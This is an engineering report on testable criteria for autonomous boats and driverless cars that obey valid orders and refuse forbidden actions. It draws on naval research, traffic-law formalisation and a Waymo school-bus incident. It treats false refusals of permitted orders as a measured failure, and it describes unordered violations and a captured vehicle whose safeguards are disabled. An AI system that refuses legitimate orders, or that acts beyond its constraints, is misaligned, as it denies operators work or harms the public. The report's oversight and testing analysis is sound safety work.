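# Testable design criteria for autonomous vehicles that obey commands and refuse forbidden actions

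## What the requirement asks and the terms needed to test it

An autonomous vehicle is a boat, submarine, aircraft or road vehicle that nobody steers, either on board or remotely. Its software picks the route, avoids obstacles and determines when a task is finished. Some underwater vehicles run like this for months. Navies use autonomous vehicles to search and patrol, and companies run them as taxis. The people who send one out cannot correct it at every moment, so they need to know beforehand that it will carry out its orders and avoid forbidden actions.

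Don Brutzman, Curtis Blais, Robert McGhee and Duane Davis of the US Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) describe that need in *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*. They write that commanders should have confidence that "offboard" systems, meaning vehicles that work away from the ship commanding them, "will do what they are told to do" and "will not do what they are forbidden to do". This confidence is supposed to come from checking the mission order, the full set of tasks, branches and constraints that a vehicle receives before it departs.

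*Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, another page from the same Naval Postgraduate School group, ends the sentence with "told not to do". This wording is weaker because it covers only the prohibitions stated in the order, whereas "forbidden" also covers traffic law, the law of the sea and the rules of engagement. The stronger wording is the one worth testing, since passengers don't list traffic laws when they give a taxi a destination.

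Neither version ensures that a vehicle given a correct order will avoid forbidden actions. For example, a boat with a faulty radar can receive a flawless mission order and still enter a prohibited area.

### How the requirement arose

The NPS researchers worked on obedience for some twenty years before they turned to prohibitions. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) traces the work back to Phoenix, an underwater vehicle about 6 feet long and 600 pounds that the school tested at sea in the mid-1990s. The top layer of its control software did the job of a submarine's captain, and the designers assumed that this required artificial intelligence in the form of programmed logical reasoning. Phoenix ran well at sea, but nobody can prove, in general, that a mission controlled by that kind of reasoning is correct.

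Its successor in the early 2000s, the 8-foot, 1,000-pound Aries, used a simpler method. Each mission was a fixed set of phases, and the outcome of each phase determined which came next. Because the set was finite, the researchers could follow every possible path through it, and they proved this way that the missions did what they had intended.

Neither vehicle had run-time ethical constraints, the group's name for limits that software checks while the vehicle is under way. In the early 2010s the researchers decided that responsible experiments with larger and more powerful robots would need them. *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking* (Brutzman, McGhee and Davis, 2012) demonstrated in simulation a version that the researchers called primitive. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) gave a more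 concrete case, in which an unmanned submarine is following an enemy submarine that escapes into a marine preserve the pursuer may not enter. The software then either abandons the mission and returns to base or passes the decision up to the command. The researchers saw no need for a machine that reasons about morals, since the limits attach to ordinary tasks such as "search" or "rendezvous".

By 2020 the group was asking "Can qualified robots correctly follow human orders?" and answering yes, based on four naval scenarios and simulation. The report giving that answer recommends a process for qualifying real vehicles as future work. The answer therefore depends largely on what "qualified" means, and no test can show it is wrong until someone specifies what a robot must do to qualify.

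### From trust to behaviour

Confidence and trust are states of a person. Two officers can watch the same boat on the same run and come away with different levels of either, and neither level measures where the boat went. However, an instrument can record the distance between the boat and a protected ship, and a third person can check that number.

Brutzman and colleagues go part of the way towards such numbers by breaking trust down into eleven properties. An order is trustworthy if, among other things, its vocabulary is fixed, its numbers lie within bounds and it contains no contradictions. Execution is trustworthy if a digital signature confirms who sent the order and a ledger shows that no message is missing. The properties are useful because a machine can check most of them, but nearly all describe orders and messages. Only the last, testing in simulation that should one day lead to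 a formal qualification, concerns what the vehicle does after it receives the order.

Suppose a commander sends an unmanned patrol boat to inspect a vessel. The boat must come within 100 m of the vessel but stay at least 500 m from a protected ship nearby. If the vessel is 800 m from the protected ship, the boat can approach from any side. At 450 m, it can inspect the vessel only from the side facing away from the ship. At less than 400 m, it cannot meet both requirements, because every point within 100 m of the vessel is less than 500 m from the ship. Ships move, so an order that was permitted when the boat left harbour can become forbidden on the way.

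The possible outcomes look like this:

| The order | What the boat does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect a vessel 800 m from the protected ship (permitted) | Inspects it and stays outside 500 m | Order obeyed |
| Inspect a vessel 800 m from the protected ship (permitted) | Does not inspect it | False refusal, if the software wrongly treated the order as forbidden or invalid; otherwise a breakdown or other failure |
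| Inspect a vessel 300 m from the protected ship (forbidden) | Stays outside 500 m because of the constraint | Refusal |
| Inspect a vessel 300 m from the protected ship (forbidden) | Goes in | Violation |
| No order that requires going inside 500 m | Goes inside 500 m anyway | Violation that nobody ordered |

A boat "refuses" an order when it does not carry it out, or stops carrying it out, because a constraint forbids it. The term implies no moral judgement by the boat. A boat whose engine dies on the way to a forbidden inspection also stays outside 500 m, and to an observer on shore this looks the same as a refusal, so the log has to show which one happened. In their 2013 design, Brutzman and colleagues counted a breach of a constraint as an ordinary task failure, which would have obscured this difference, although they already suggested separating constraint breaches from other failures.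 The group later added a third outcome, "exception", to "success" and "failure".

Testers who build a plan from a list of orders will leave out the last row of the table. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) lists among its safety challenges an autonomous system "causing unintended harm to complete its mission". The patrol boat would do this if it cut through the 500 m zone to take the shortest course to a legal inspection. It would then have obeyed its order and committed a violation in the same run, and a tester who gives each run a single mark could record only one of those facts.

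A single score also misleads in another way. In a test of 100 orders, 90 permitted and 10 forbidden, a boat that obeys every order scores 90 per cent despite committing ten violations. A boat that refuses every order commits no violations in this test but is useless. A tester therefore needs to measure separately the share of permitted orders the boat carried out and the share of forbidden orders it refused. Violations that nobody ordered need a third measure, the number per hour or mile of operation, because there is no order to divide by.

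### A taxi and a school bus

The same problem has already arisen on public roads. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty driverless Waymo taxi came upon such a bus in Austin. According to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the taxi was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

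Nobody had ordered the taxi to pass the bus. The remote assistant gave it incorrect information, and the software acted on it. This fits an industry standard cited by the NTSB, which describes remote assistance as information or advice. The incident belongs in the last row of the table, and a test that gave the taxi only good and bad orders would have missed it.

The wording of the law also matters in deciding when a test should end. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, Waymo described taxis that had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then moved off before its signals had ended. A test that ended once the taxi stopped would have passed many of them. A taxi that stays put long after the bus has left makes the opposite error, because it fails to carry out a valid and permitted trip.

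When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, it asked how Waymo had designed its system to comply with school bus law and whether the system could do so. The second question is still open. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether Waymo's software fix had worked, since most of the incidents came after the company said the fix was complete.

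### The working terms

An order is any instruction to the vehicle from a person or a system, whether or not the sender is entitled to give it. If a fishing skipper radios the patrol boat to turn away, that is an order, though the boat should probably ignore it. The control entity is the person or software with authority to command the vehicle at a given moment. In the Department of Defense guide, a human "command entity" grants that authority and can revoke or transfer it. Suppose the commander puts a watch officer in charge of the boat until noon and a planning program after that. If the watch officer sends a course change at 12:05, it is still an order, but it no longer comes from the control entity.

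A prohibition is an action or outcome that the vehicle must not bring about, whether or not it is ordered to. Engineers turn a prohibition into a constraint by writing it so that a machine can check it. For example, no instrument can check "Keep well clear of the protected ship", but it could become the constraint "At least 500 m between the two hulls, from launch to recovery". A precondition, such as "launch only with a working radar", becomes a constraint in the same way. Brutzman and colleagues insisted in 2013 that the question of whether a constraint is met must always have a determinable answer. In their design, the answer was a single yes or no, which could come from a supervising person, a simulation or the vehicle's own sensors. This is hard to guarantee at sea, because a boat that loses track of the ship in fog or through a sensor failure cannot determine the answer.

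A vehicle that cannot continue needs a safe state to fall back to. The Department of Defense guide defines this as a state in which the system can do no harm to people or other entities, but very few vehicles at sea or on a road can ever reach such a state. If the patrol boat stops its engine, it drifts, and the tide may carry it inside the 500 m limit without any order or manoeuvre. A more workable definition is a condition whose risk is acceptable in the vehicle's present surroundings. Under this definition, standing still is usually a safe state for a taxi on a quiet street but not on a level crossing, where it is very dangerous.

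Any claim about a vehicle also depends on its operational design domain, the stated conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic in which it is meant to work. For the patrol boat, these might be daylight, waves below 1.5 m and no more than ten other vessels within radar range. A good result in those conditions is weak evidence of how the boat would perform in a storm at night. The domain can also shrink after the vehicle enters service. In 2026 NHTSA recorded that Waymo's software might let a taxi slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. While engineers worked on a full remedy, the company tightened the weather limits on its operations and updated its maps.

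Verification means showing that a system meets its written specification. Validation means showing that the specification and the system achieve what people wanted in real use. In a 2012 simulation, Brutzman and colleagues ran a search-and-sample mission through every possible sequence of answers and agreed that it did what they had meant when they wrote the orders. They then questioned one of the orders, asking why the vehicle should go home after failing to get a sample in the first area when it could have tried the second. They wrote that only a higher authority could say whether this was a mistake. The mission had passed verification, but validation had raised a question that more checking against the same orders could not settle.

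Some documents use these two words differently. The Department of Defense glossary almost reverses them, using "validation" for the check against specified requirements. The NPS group writes of "validating" mission orders when it means checking their form and logic, which is verification in the sense above.

### The order of the work

Engineers and lawyers first write criteria that state which orders the vehicle must carry out, which actions are forbidden, and what an instrument must record in each case. They must also decide at this stage whether a machine should ever refuse a human order, because the software has to be written to handle that case. Before launch, planners check each mission order for gaps and contradictions, the step the NPS method addresses. Designers build in ways to enforce the limits while the vehicle is moving, because conditions change after the order is sent. Testers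 then try the vehicle with permitted orders, forbidden orders and no orders at all, and evaluators decide whether the results are good enough. Finally, an official decides whether to approve the vehicle under military or civil rules, usually without having seen any of the test runs, and must therefore rely on the record.

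## Turning laws and rules into statements a test can check

Rule 226 of the UK Highway Code requires drivers to use headlights when visibility is "seriously reduced", generally when they cannot see for more than 100 metres. They may also use fog lights, but must switch them off when visibility improves. A human driver can follow the rule as written, but a tester of a driverless car also needs to know how to measure visibility, how much it must improve before the fog lights go off, and what the car should do if it cannot determine the visibility.

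Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, worked through all 307 rules of the Code by hand and wrote 313 short program statements for driverless cars. A car sends the program a description of its situation and gets back the actions that the Code requires or recommends. Their handling of rule 226 shows how they did this and where mistakes are easy to make.

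### One rule, step by step

The engineer splits a single rule by circumstance. Collenette and colleagues split rule 226 into one statement for bad visibility (headlights and fog lights on) and another for clear visibility (fog lights off).

Next the engineer writes down whom the rule binds, when it applies and what its exceptions are. Some rules in the Code make no sense for a machine, such as the one against wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility. Most rules do not apply in an emergency, so each statement is labelled "standard" or "emergency". Each action also has a "must", which has legal backing, or a "should", which does not. A small mistake in this wording changes the test. For example, Rule 226 permits fog lights in bad visibility but does not recommend them. The program does recommend them, so a tester relying on it would mark down a car that lawfully left them off.

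The third step replaces each word with something that a sensor or log can record. "Headlights on" is easy to check because a log can record the current through the lamps. "Visibility seriously reduced" is harder because the program treats it as a belief reported by the car, and Collenette and colleagues assume that the report is truthful. A car with a camera that cannot recognise fog would get the wrong advice, follow it and appear to comply. The tester therefore needs a measurement from outside the car, such as one from a roadside visibility meter.

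The Code sets the threshold at "generally" 100 m, and the program leaves the number out. A test must specify an exact distance, as well as a second one for "improves", perhaps 150 m. Otherwise the lights will flick on and off as visibility varies between 99 and 101 m.

The last step is to choose a default for each duty when facts are unknown. Without one, if the car reports neither reduced nor clear visibility, neither statement applies and rule 226 has no effect. When the car cannot determine visibility, its headlights should go on, since they do little harm on a clear day. Its fog lights should stay off, because they dazzle other road users and rule 236 therefore bans them unless visibility is seriously reduced.

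### From a risk question to a contract

Military buyers often start from something vaguer than a traffic rule. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (2021), Stumborg, Roh and Rosen collected 4,641 concerns about autonomous systems from almost 200 documents, including some by campaigners against autonomous weapons. After removing duplicates and anything they considered untestable, they had 565 questions in 13 groups. All three work at the Center for Naval Analyses, a US government-funded research centre. The Defense Technical Information Center holds their report as AD1181791.

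One of the questions is whether a system can recognise symbols that mark protected people and objects, such as a red cross or red crescent. Changing "Can the system recognise" to "The system shall recognise" makes this a contractual requirement, and a vendor who fails to meet one generally does not get paid. Programme managers sort requirements into "threshold" requirements, which the system must meet, and "objective" ones, which are nice to have.

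Stumborg and colleagues call the result measurable and testable, but "shall recognise" doesn't specify the test conditions or the required accuracy. One tester could show the system a clean flag at 50 m at noon, another a muddy one at 500 m at dusk, and they would reach opposite verdicts. A usable version might read: "In daylight, at up to 300 m, the system shall detect at least 99 of 100 red crosses one metre wide, and shall report a red cross in at most 1 of 100 scenes without one." Without the limit on false reports, a system that reported a red cross in every scene would pass.

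Other questions are much further from being testable. One asks whether the system can tell benign from hostile intentions, which Stumborg and colleagues expect to need extensive basic research. They also stress that the list is there to choose from. A buyer or commander can accept a risk instead of writing a requirement about it, so a contract based on AD1181791 covers only the questions chosen for it.

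### Two formal languages

Once a rule has measurable parts, engineers often write it in a formal language so software can check it. Deontic logic deals with what somebody ought to do, and temporal logic with when things are true.

| Operator | Meaning | Example for the patrol boat |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | The boat ought to bring this about | Report its position every minute |
| Permission | The boat has no obligation to avoid this | Approach the vessel from the north |
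| Prohibition | The boat has an obligation to avoid this | Enter the 500 m zone |
| Always | True at every moment | At least 500 m from the protected ship |
| Eventually | True at some moment | Within 100 m of the vessel |
| Until | One thing stays true up to the moment another becomes true | Hold position until the control entity confirms the target |

A duty expressed with the temporal operator "eventually" needs a deadline before a test can show that it was broken. Without one, however long the test runs, the boat could still inspect the vessel later. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) adds deadlines to the international collision regulations at sea. In its formula, whenever an encounter persists, the vessel that has to give way must manoeuvre within a set time and clear the risk of collision within twice that time.

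In standard temporal logic, "A until B" requires B to happen eventually. This makes "until" too strong for the Texas duty to remain stopped until a school bus turns off its signals. If the bus's stop arm jams and its signals never turn off, a taxi that keeps waiting behind it violates the formula. A weaker operator, "release", allows the taxi to wait forever.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) explain in *Algorithmic Ethics* that temporal logic alone cannot express a duty. If something is always true, it is true now, but a car that ought to change lanes may not be changing lanes. Suppose a programmer gives the patrol boat's reasoning software "the boat is always outside 500 m" as a fact. If the boat is then at 470 m, its sensor readings contradict that fact, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Deontic logic can represent the duty and its breach together, and can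 add a second duty that applies after the breach, such as "leave by the shortest safe course". The temporal formula is enough for a tester who only wants to compare a log with the rule afterwards.

### The patrol boat rule

For the patrol boat the formula is "always, from launch to recovery, the distance between the two hulls is at least 500 m". The margin is a score for how well the boat kept to it:

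margin = smallest distance recorded − 500 m

A closest approach of 620 m scores +120, while one of 470 m scores −30 and is a violation. The average distance doesn't matter, because a boat that spends six hours at 3 km and ten seconds at 470 m has still broken the rule.

An "always" rule takes its score from the worst moment, and an "eventually" rule from the best. For the order to come within 100 m of the vessel, the score is 100 minus the boat's closest distance in metres, so a boat that gets to 80 m scores +20. Two conditions joined by "and" usually get the lower of their two scores. Here that would be −30, which would hide the successful inspection, so testers should keep both scores.

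The criterion should include the logging rate, because the boat may have come closer than the smallest distance recorded. If the log has one position every 10 seconds and the distance can change by 10 m per second, the boat could come 50 m closer between two readings of 520 m and go back out, reaching 470 m unrecorded. With one reading per second, it could come at most 5 m closer between two equal readings.

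Measurements also have errors. If each distance could be wrong by up to 20 m, a recorded closest approach of 510 m against a 500 m minimum means a margin between −10 and +30 m, and a cautious tester uses the −10. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on Spec*, built intervals like this into a monitor for the collision regulations, where the main uncertainty is what the other vessel will do next. Their formula describes a danger, an encounter that lasts throughout a short window in the near future. The cautious value is therefore the upper end of the interval, and the vessel turns away as soon as that end becomes positive.

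They tested it in a laboratory pool with a model tugboat 1 m long and a model drillship 2.6 m long. The monitor detected all 40 encounters, half of them in waves, and the models never collided. With a monitor that used a single predicted path, five of 40 encounters were missed and the models collided five times. With time to closest approach, a simpler and common measure, one encounter was missed and the models collided once. Intervals did much better than a single path, but their advantage over the simpler measure rests on very few cases.

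If the protected ship disappears from the radar, one workable rule is to assume that it is heading for the boat at top speed. A ship that can do 8 m per second could be 480 m closer after a minute, so the boat would have to stay 980 m from the ship's last known position. If the log itself has no positions for that minute, the run is inconclusive and shouldn't count as a pass.

The formula can also give a negative margin that the boat did not cause. If a fast ship steers straight at the boat, the distance will fall below 500 m whatever the boat does. A prohibition concerns what the vehicle brings about, so testers can keep the margin as a record of what happened and add a second condition to determine who caused it, for example that the boat's own movement always increases the distance once it is below 600 m.

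### What a vehicle can guarantee alone

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas encountered the same difficulty with a published controller that takes a car onto and off a highway. Earlier work had shown that no collisions occur if every car uses this controller. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas modeled the controller as a finite set of states and actions, with weights for how desirable each step is. They then applied model checking, in which software examines every possible path through a model. In their logic, a car ought to ensure an outcome if all of its best available actions guarantee it, whatever other cars do.

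The software confirmed that the car could enter the highway, that it could reach the exit lane within four steps and that a future without collisions was possible. However, the obligation to ensure that there is never a collision failed in every state except the one in which the car has given up merging, because a reckless driver can hit the car in any of the others. Even the weaker obligation to ensure no collision at the next step failed. These failures don't show that the controller drives badly, because one car cannot meet such obligations alone.

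They then added a second car that usually avoided collisions, and weighted the model heavily towards yielding. The car that was about to merge now had an obligation not to collide at the next step. When they changed the weights so that refusing to yield also counted as a best action, the car lost that obligation and was permitted to drive assertively, and even aggressively. Changing a few numbers inside a controller can thus remove a prohibition without anybody editing a rule. These results come from a small model and show which obligations the controller has, but testing is needed to find out whether a real car meets them.

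### A traffic rule with an exception

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 rules that German courts have derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. One rule forbids a vehicle's body or cargo from sticking out over a solid centre line. Another allows properly stowed cargo to stick out if keeping it inside the line would endanger traffic on the right and letting it cross would not endanger oncoming traffic.

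For example, on a driverless lorry with a wide load, the instrument measures the sideways distance from the line to the outermost point of the bodywork, and separately to the outermost point of the load. Each distance is negative if that part is over the line. The formula for the bodywork is "always at least 0", and the formula for the load is "always at least 0, or the exception holds". The engineer must also define "danger" in numbers, and might say that traffic on the right is in danger if it would have less than 1.5 m of room, and that oncoming traffic is safe if no vehicle will arrive within 10 seconds.

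Now the lorry passes a cyclist with its load 0.2 m over the line. If the load had stayed inside the line, the cyclist would have had 1.3 m of room. If the road ahead is empty for 10 seconds, the exception holds and there is no violation. If an oncoming car is 6 seconds away, the lorry has committed a violation and should have waited behind the cyclist. If a bend hides the oncoming lane, the lorry's sensors cannot confirm that the exception holds. This should also count as a violation, because otherwise vehicles with worse sensors would be freer to cross the line.

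### When two rules conflict

When two rules conflict, often nobody has written an exception. Suppose the patrol boat is 520 m from the protected ship when a tanker approaches, and the collision regulations require a turn that would bring the boat to 470 m from the ship. The boat cannot make that turn and stay outside the zone, so the criteria have to state which rule takes priority.

Engineers can write such a ranking as a rulebook. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines each rule as a measure of how badly an action violates it, with zero for full compliance. One action is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more badly, there is a higher-priority rule it violates less badly. If collision avoidance has the highest priority, turning (no collision, 30 m inside the zone) is better than holding course (outside the zone, but a collision). If the boat could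 have stopped safely at 520 m, that would have been better than both. A tester should look for such an alternative before accepting a conflict between rules as an excuse for violating one.

The vehicle may also have caused the conflict between rules. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that starts overtaking a long truck and then reaches a no-overtaking sign with no room to get back into its lane. The paper ranks collision avoidance above the overtaking rule, which would excuse the car for staying out. The car's mistake was starting to overtake, so the test has to cover that moment too.

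A ranking of rules can leave some of them unranked relative to each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of the safety of property and the safety of animals, which designers might choose not to rank. If the result of a test depends on which of those two rules takes priority, the rulebook can't determine it and a person has to decide.

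The right order of priority also varies. Collenette and colleagues found an implicit order in the Highway Code but did not build it into their program. In it, a police officer directing traffic overrides temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) sorts British and American traffic rules into four levels by legal force. An ambulance on duty may need a different order, and *ScenicRules* (2026) suggests that the ambulance's progress could rank above the rule against driving into oncoming traffic. Somebody should write the order down before the test, because afterwards a manufacturer could pick the order that excuses whatever its vehicle did.

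### Letting a language model do the translation

Doing all of this by hand is slow. According to the 2025 survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, most research has covered only part of the traffic rules, such as those for highway driving, and encoding even one jurisdiction's full code and keeping it up to date would be daunting. A vehicle that crosses a border may need a different set of rules, since turning right on red is legal in most US states but illegal in some countries.

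Researchers have therefore turned to language models, which are now the most common way to translate plain language into temporal logic, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a pipeline that derives the legal requirements for driving in a given traffic scenario.

The published error rates are high. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reports that an earlier system using GPT-4 translated traffic rules with 72.91 per cent accuracy. Zin and colleagues gave their 20 German rules to GPT-4.1. It translated 12 correctly from ordinary English and 11 from a more regimented English. It got 15 right when the prompt made it identify who does what, under which conditions and with which exceptions, and then describe the road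 scene before writing any logic. The test was small and covered only one road marking. Both models are also old, so newer ones may well do better.

The kinds of error are more worrying than the error rate. GPT-4.1 wrote "and" instead of "or" in a rule about lanes marked for going straight ahead or turning left. It tended to turn rules like "stop until the light turns green" into permanent bans, partly because the target language, Prolog, has no built-in operators for time. It captured many exceptions introduced by "unless", but did not reliably establish which of two conflicting rules takes priority. The best of the three methods failed on the only rule with a measured distance, which bans stopping less than 3 m from the line or where it would obstruct other traffic.

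A formula that mistranslates a rule can still run without an error message, so testers may not notice that its verdicts on a vehicle are wrong. Before relying on a translation, they can try it on a few situations with known answers. For the 3 m rule, these would include cars stopped at 2.9 m and 3.1 m on an empty road, and one stopped at 3.1 m that blocks a bus.

### Words without numbers

The procedure is hard to apply to words like "reasonable", "proportionate" and "due regard". Zin and colleagues note that legal drafters choose open-ended terms on purpose, to leave room for circumstances. Given such terms, GPT-4.1 often wrote a condition like "safe distance" without specifying the distance. Human experts have the same difficulty. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalised rules from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a proposal by Intel's Mobileye division for how driverless cars should behave, but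 left out two of the six as too vague, including one to be careful in areas with limited visibility. At sea, "safe distance" and "shall give way" lack standard numerical definitions, according to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025). In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), Charisi, Dennis and colleagues argue that a machine can implement a general guideline only in a reduced form, with one fixed interpretation.

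One reply is to use narrower proxies. UK drivers have a legal duty to be considerate, which Collenette and colleagues did not try to define. They simulated one car that followed all of the program's advice and another that followed only the "musts". The second car turned right in front of oncoming traffic, and they would have failed it on a driving test. The "musts" included "be considerate", but this made no difference because nobody had specified what the car should do about it. People watching the simulation noticed the problem. Collenette and colleagues suggest that the Code's specific "should" rules can partly stand in for consideration. That seems right, but these proxies only catch the kinds of inconsiderate driving that somebody thought of beforehand.

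Stumborg and colleagues use proxies on a larger scale. The Department of Defense wants its AI to be "traceable", and they propose to count a system as traceable if the answer is "yes" to all 53 questions in one of their groups. An engineer can use this definition, although Stumborg and colleagues admit that a few of the questions contain vague words, such as "suspect". Another question asks whether there is a documented policy on keeping training data, and a vendor could answer "yes" without following the policy.

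A second reply is to have a person confirm the decision. Stumborg and colleagues argue that a machine may reach a conclusion even on a question like proportionality, as long as it does not act on that conclusion without human approval. Testers can check that the patrol boat asked, that it waited, and that the answer came from its control entity. These checks do not show whether the answer was sound. A person can get even a much simpler question wrong, as the remote assistant in Austin did when asked whether a school bus had its signals on.

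The third option is to leave the task out of the vehicle's domain. Stumborg and colleagues list not using a system as one way to deal with its risks, though they add that this can create risks too. The patrol boat would inspect vessels but never use force, so it would never have to judge whether force is proportionate, and it is easy to test that it never fires. This works for separate acts, but not for duties that apply to the whole voyage. A boat owes due regard to other ships whenever it is at sea, and it can't ask a person about every course change. For those duties the criteria have to rely on proxies such as distance, speed and time to give way. Each criterion should name the legal term it stands for, so that the approving official does not mistake passing the distance, speed and time tests for a finding that the boat showed due regard.

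## Criteria for obeying orders

Suppose the patrol boat is on its way to inspect a vessel when the watch officer recalls it. The boat has clearly obeyed if it turns for home at once. But if it turns four minutes later, or turns because a stranger sent the recall, whether it passes depends on criteria that someone must write before the test.

The Department of Defense guide of 2021 is a useful starting point. It contains 36 short safety rules, which it calls precepts, and four of them cover most of what obedience involves:

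- **DSP-2:** the vehicle should fulfil valid commands only from the control entity.
- **DSP-8:** it should have an abort function that puts it in a safe state.
- **DSP-11:** it should move to a preconfigured safe state after a failure that affects safety.
- **OSP-12:** one operator should keep control while control passes to another.

The precepts are guidance, so a programme can depart from one if it records an engineering reason and the official who accepts the risk approves. None of the four contains a number, and the Department leaves each programme's testers to derive measurable criteria.

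### Valid orders

The Department calls a command valid if the vehicle is allowed or able to perform it in its current mode. The vehicle should recognise and report an invalid command. Instead of performing it, the vehicle should take a predefined action, which may be to do nothing.

An order is therefore "valid" only if it is genuine, its sender is the control entity at that moment, it is still current, and the boat can carry it out in its present mode. The boat should log the result of each check, because a tester who sees only "invalid" can't distinguish a rejected forgery from a false refusal. A further check is whether a genuine order breaks a constraint. If it does, the boat refuses the order, so this check needs its own criteria.

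The basic measure is the share of valid orders that the boat accepts. Suppose the watch officer sends 100 valid orders, 90 reach the boat and it accepts 89. The boat has accepted 98.9 per cent of the orders it received but only 89 per cent of those sent. The first figure measures the boat's software and the second the whole system, including the radio. A commander cares mainly about the second, but an engineer needs both to find the fault. The tester should also count how many of the 89 accepted orders the boat completed.

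### Who sent it

A digital signature lets the boat check where an order came from. The sender's computer reduces the order to a short number called a hash, then makes the signature by combining the hash with a private key that only the sender holds. The boat calculates the hash of the order it received and uses the sender's public key to check that the signature matches. If somebody changes "500 m" to "300 m" on the way, the hash changes and the check fails. A harmless extra space would also change the hash, so the signature standard that Brutzman and colleagues adopted puts every order into one fixed format before hashing it.

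A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly these words, but not that the order is lawful. If the commander signs an order to inspect the vessel 300 m from the protected ship, the order is still forbidden even though the signature is valid. The signature also doesn't show that the owner still has control of the key, that the order is recent or that the sender is still in charge. For example, the watch officer's key still produces valid signatures at 12:05, after the planning program has taken over.

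Brutzman and colleagues also want orders to carry signatures that investigators can use. In their scenario, an opponent captures a friendly vehicle, disables its safeguards and orders it to attack a neutral force. Investigators could later show that no friendly commander had signed the order, which would help to assign blame but would not have stopped the attack.

The criterion for forgeries is the share of unauthenticated orders that the boat rejects, and the threshold should be 100%. The test set should include orders with no signature, orders altered after signing, and orders signed with an unknown or cancelled key. Testers should mix in genuine orders to check that the boat accepts them, because a boat with a broken radio would also ignore every forgery.

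### Acknowledgement and response time

"Acknowledged" can mean that the boat received an order, accepted it or started to carry it out. Each of these needs a separate log entry. If the boat replies "received" to an order to return and then rejects it, the watch officer may believe that the boat is on its way back. The Department wants the control display to report a rejected command "immediately", which a tester might define as within two seconds.

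The time limit for acting on an order should depend on what happens if the boat acts late. Suppose the boat must stay at least 500 m from the protected ship and needs 50 m to turn away. If it is 600 m away and heading straight for the ship at 10 m per second when the officer sends the recall, it must start turning within 50 m, or five seconds. The combined delays of the radio, the software and the rudder must fit within that time.

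The worst run counts for response time, as it does for distance. A boat that responds in one second nine times and in 30 seconds once averages 3.9 seconds, which is within the limit, but in the slow run it would have come within 250 m of the ship.

A mismatch between the officer's clock and the boat's also distorts the measured response time. If the officer's clock is three seconds ahead, a five-second response appears to take two. Testers can set both clocks by satellite, or time the whole exchange on one of them.

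### Old, missing and repeated orders

A genuine order can arrive too late. Suppose the radio network delays the order "inspect the vessel" by ten minutes, and in that time the vessel drifts closer to the protected ship, from 800 m away to 300 m. The Department recommends considering a time of validity for commands that affect safety, and a limit on how long undelivered messages stay valid. With an expiry time of 60 seconds, the boat would reject the delayed order.

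A recall, by contrast, could stay valid until the end of the mission, because coming home late is usually better than not coming home. Each order also needs a number that the boat accepts only once, so that a recall recorded yesterday won't work if someone plays it back today.

Numbering the orders also lets the boat detect missing ones. Brutzman and colleagues warn that missing even one message can invalidate the actions that follow. If the boat receives orders 41 and 43 but not 42, the missing order may have changed the minimum distance. If order 43 is "resume the inspection", the boat should ask for order 42 before acting, but if order 43 is a recall, it should obey at once.

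When an acknowledgement gets lost, the officer will probably resend the order. The boat should acknowledge the repeat without carrying out the order again. This matters most for relative orders, because a boat that receives "turn 30 degrees left" twice may turn 60 degrees, whereas repeating "steer 270 degrees" is harmless.

### Handover and disagreement

Under OSP-12, the outgoing operator keeps control until the incoming operator confirms having all the data needed to run the vehicle. The outgoing operator then sends a message telling the incoming one to take over. If this message gets lost, the outgoing operator may think the handover is complete while the incoming one is still waiting, and nobody is steering. Adding another confirmation doesn't solve the problem, because that one can get lost too.

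One solution is for the boat to keep the authoritative record of who controls it. Each handover gets a new number, and the boat rejects steering orders that carry an old one. To test this, both operators send conflicting orders throughout a handover. The record must always list exactly one operator, and the boat must follow only that operator's orders. Testers should also measure how long either operator's screen showed the wrong name.

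The Department notes that a control station with technical problems may be unable to transfer control as the procedure requires, so another operator may have to take it. A test plan therefore needs to include a forced takeover, authorised by the commander, with the first station switched off.

If a person and a program disagree, the Department lets the human operator revoke the program's authority, and the boat should then stop taking the program's orders. The Department also suggests that several people may need the power to abort during training or tests on a range. This is a sensible exception to having one controller, because still only one person can steer the boat. However, each extra key that can stop the boat adds risk, because an opponent could steal it.

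### Abort

An abort ends the current task and puts the boat in a safe state, whereas a recall is a new order to sail home. The Department wants the abort function to be separate from the AI software, perhaps with its own radio path, so that a fault in that software can't block it. Testers should therefore freeze the navigation software before sending an abort, because a test with everything working wouldn't show whether the two are separate.

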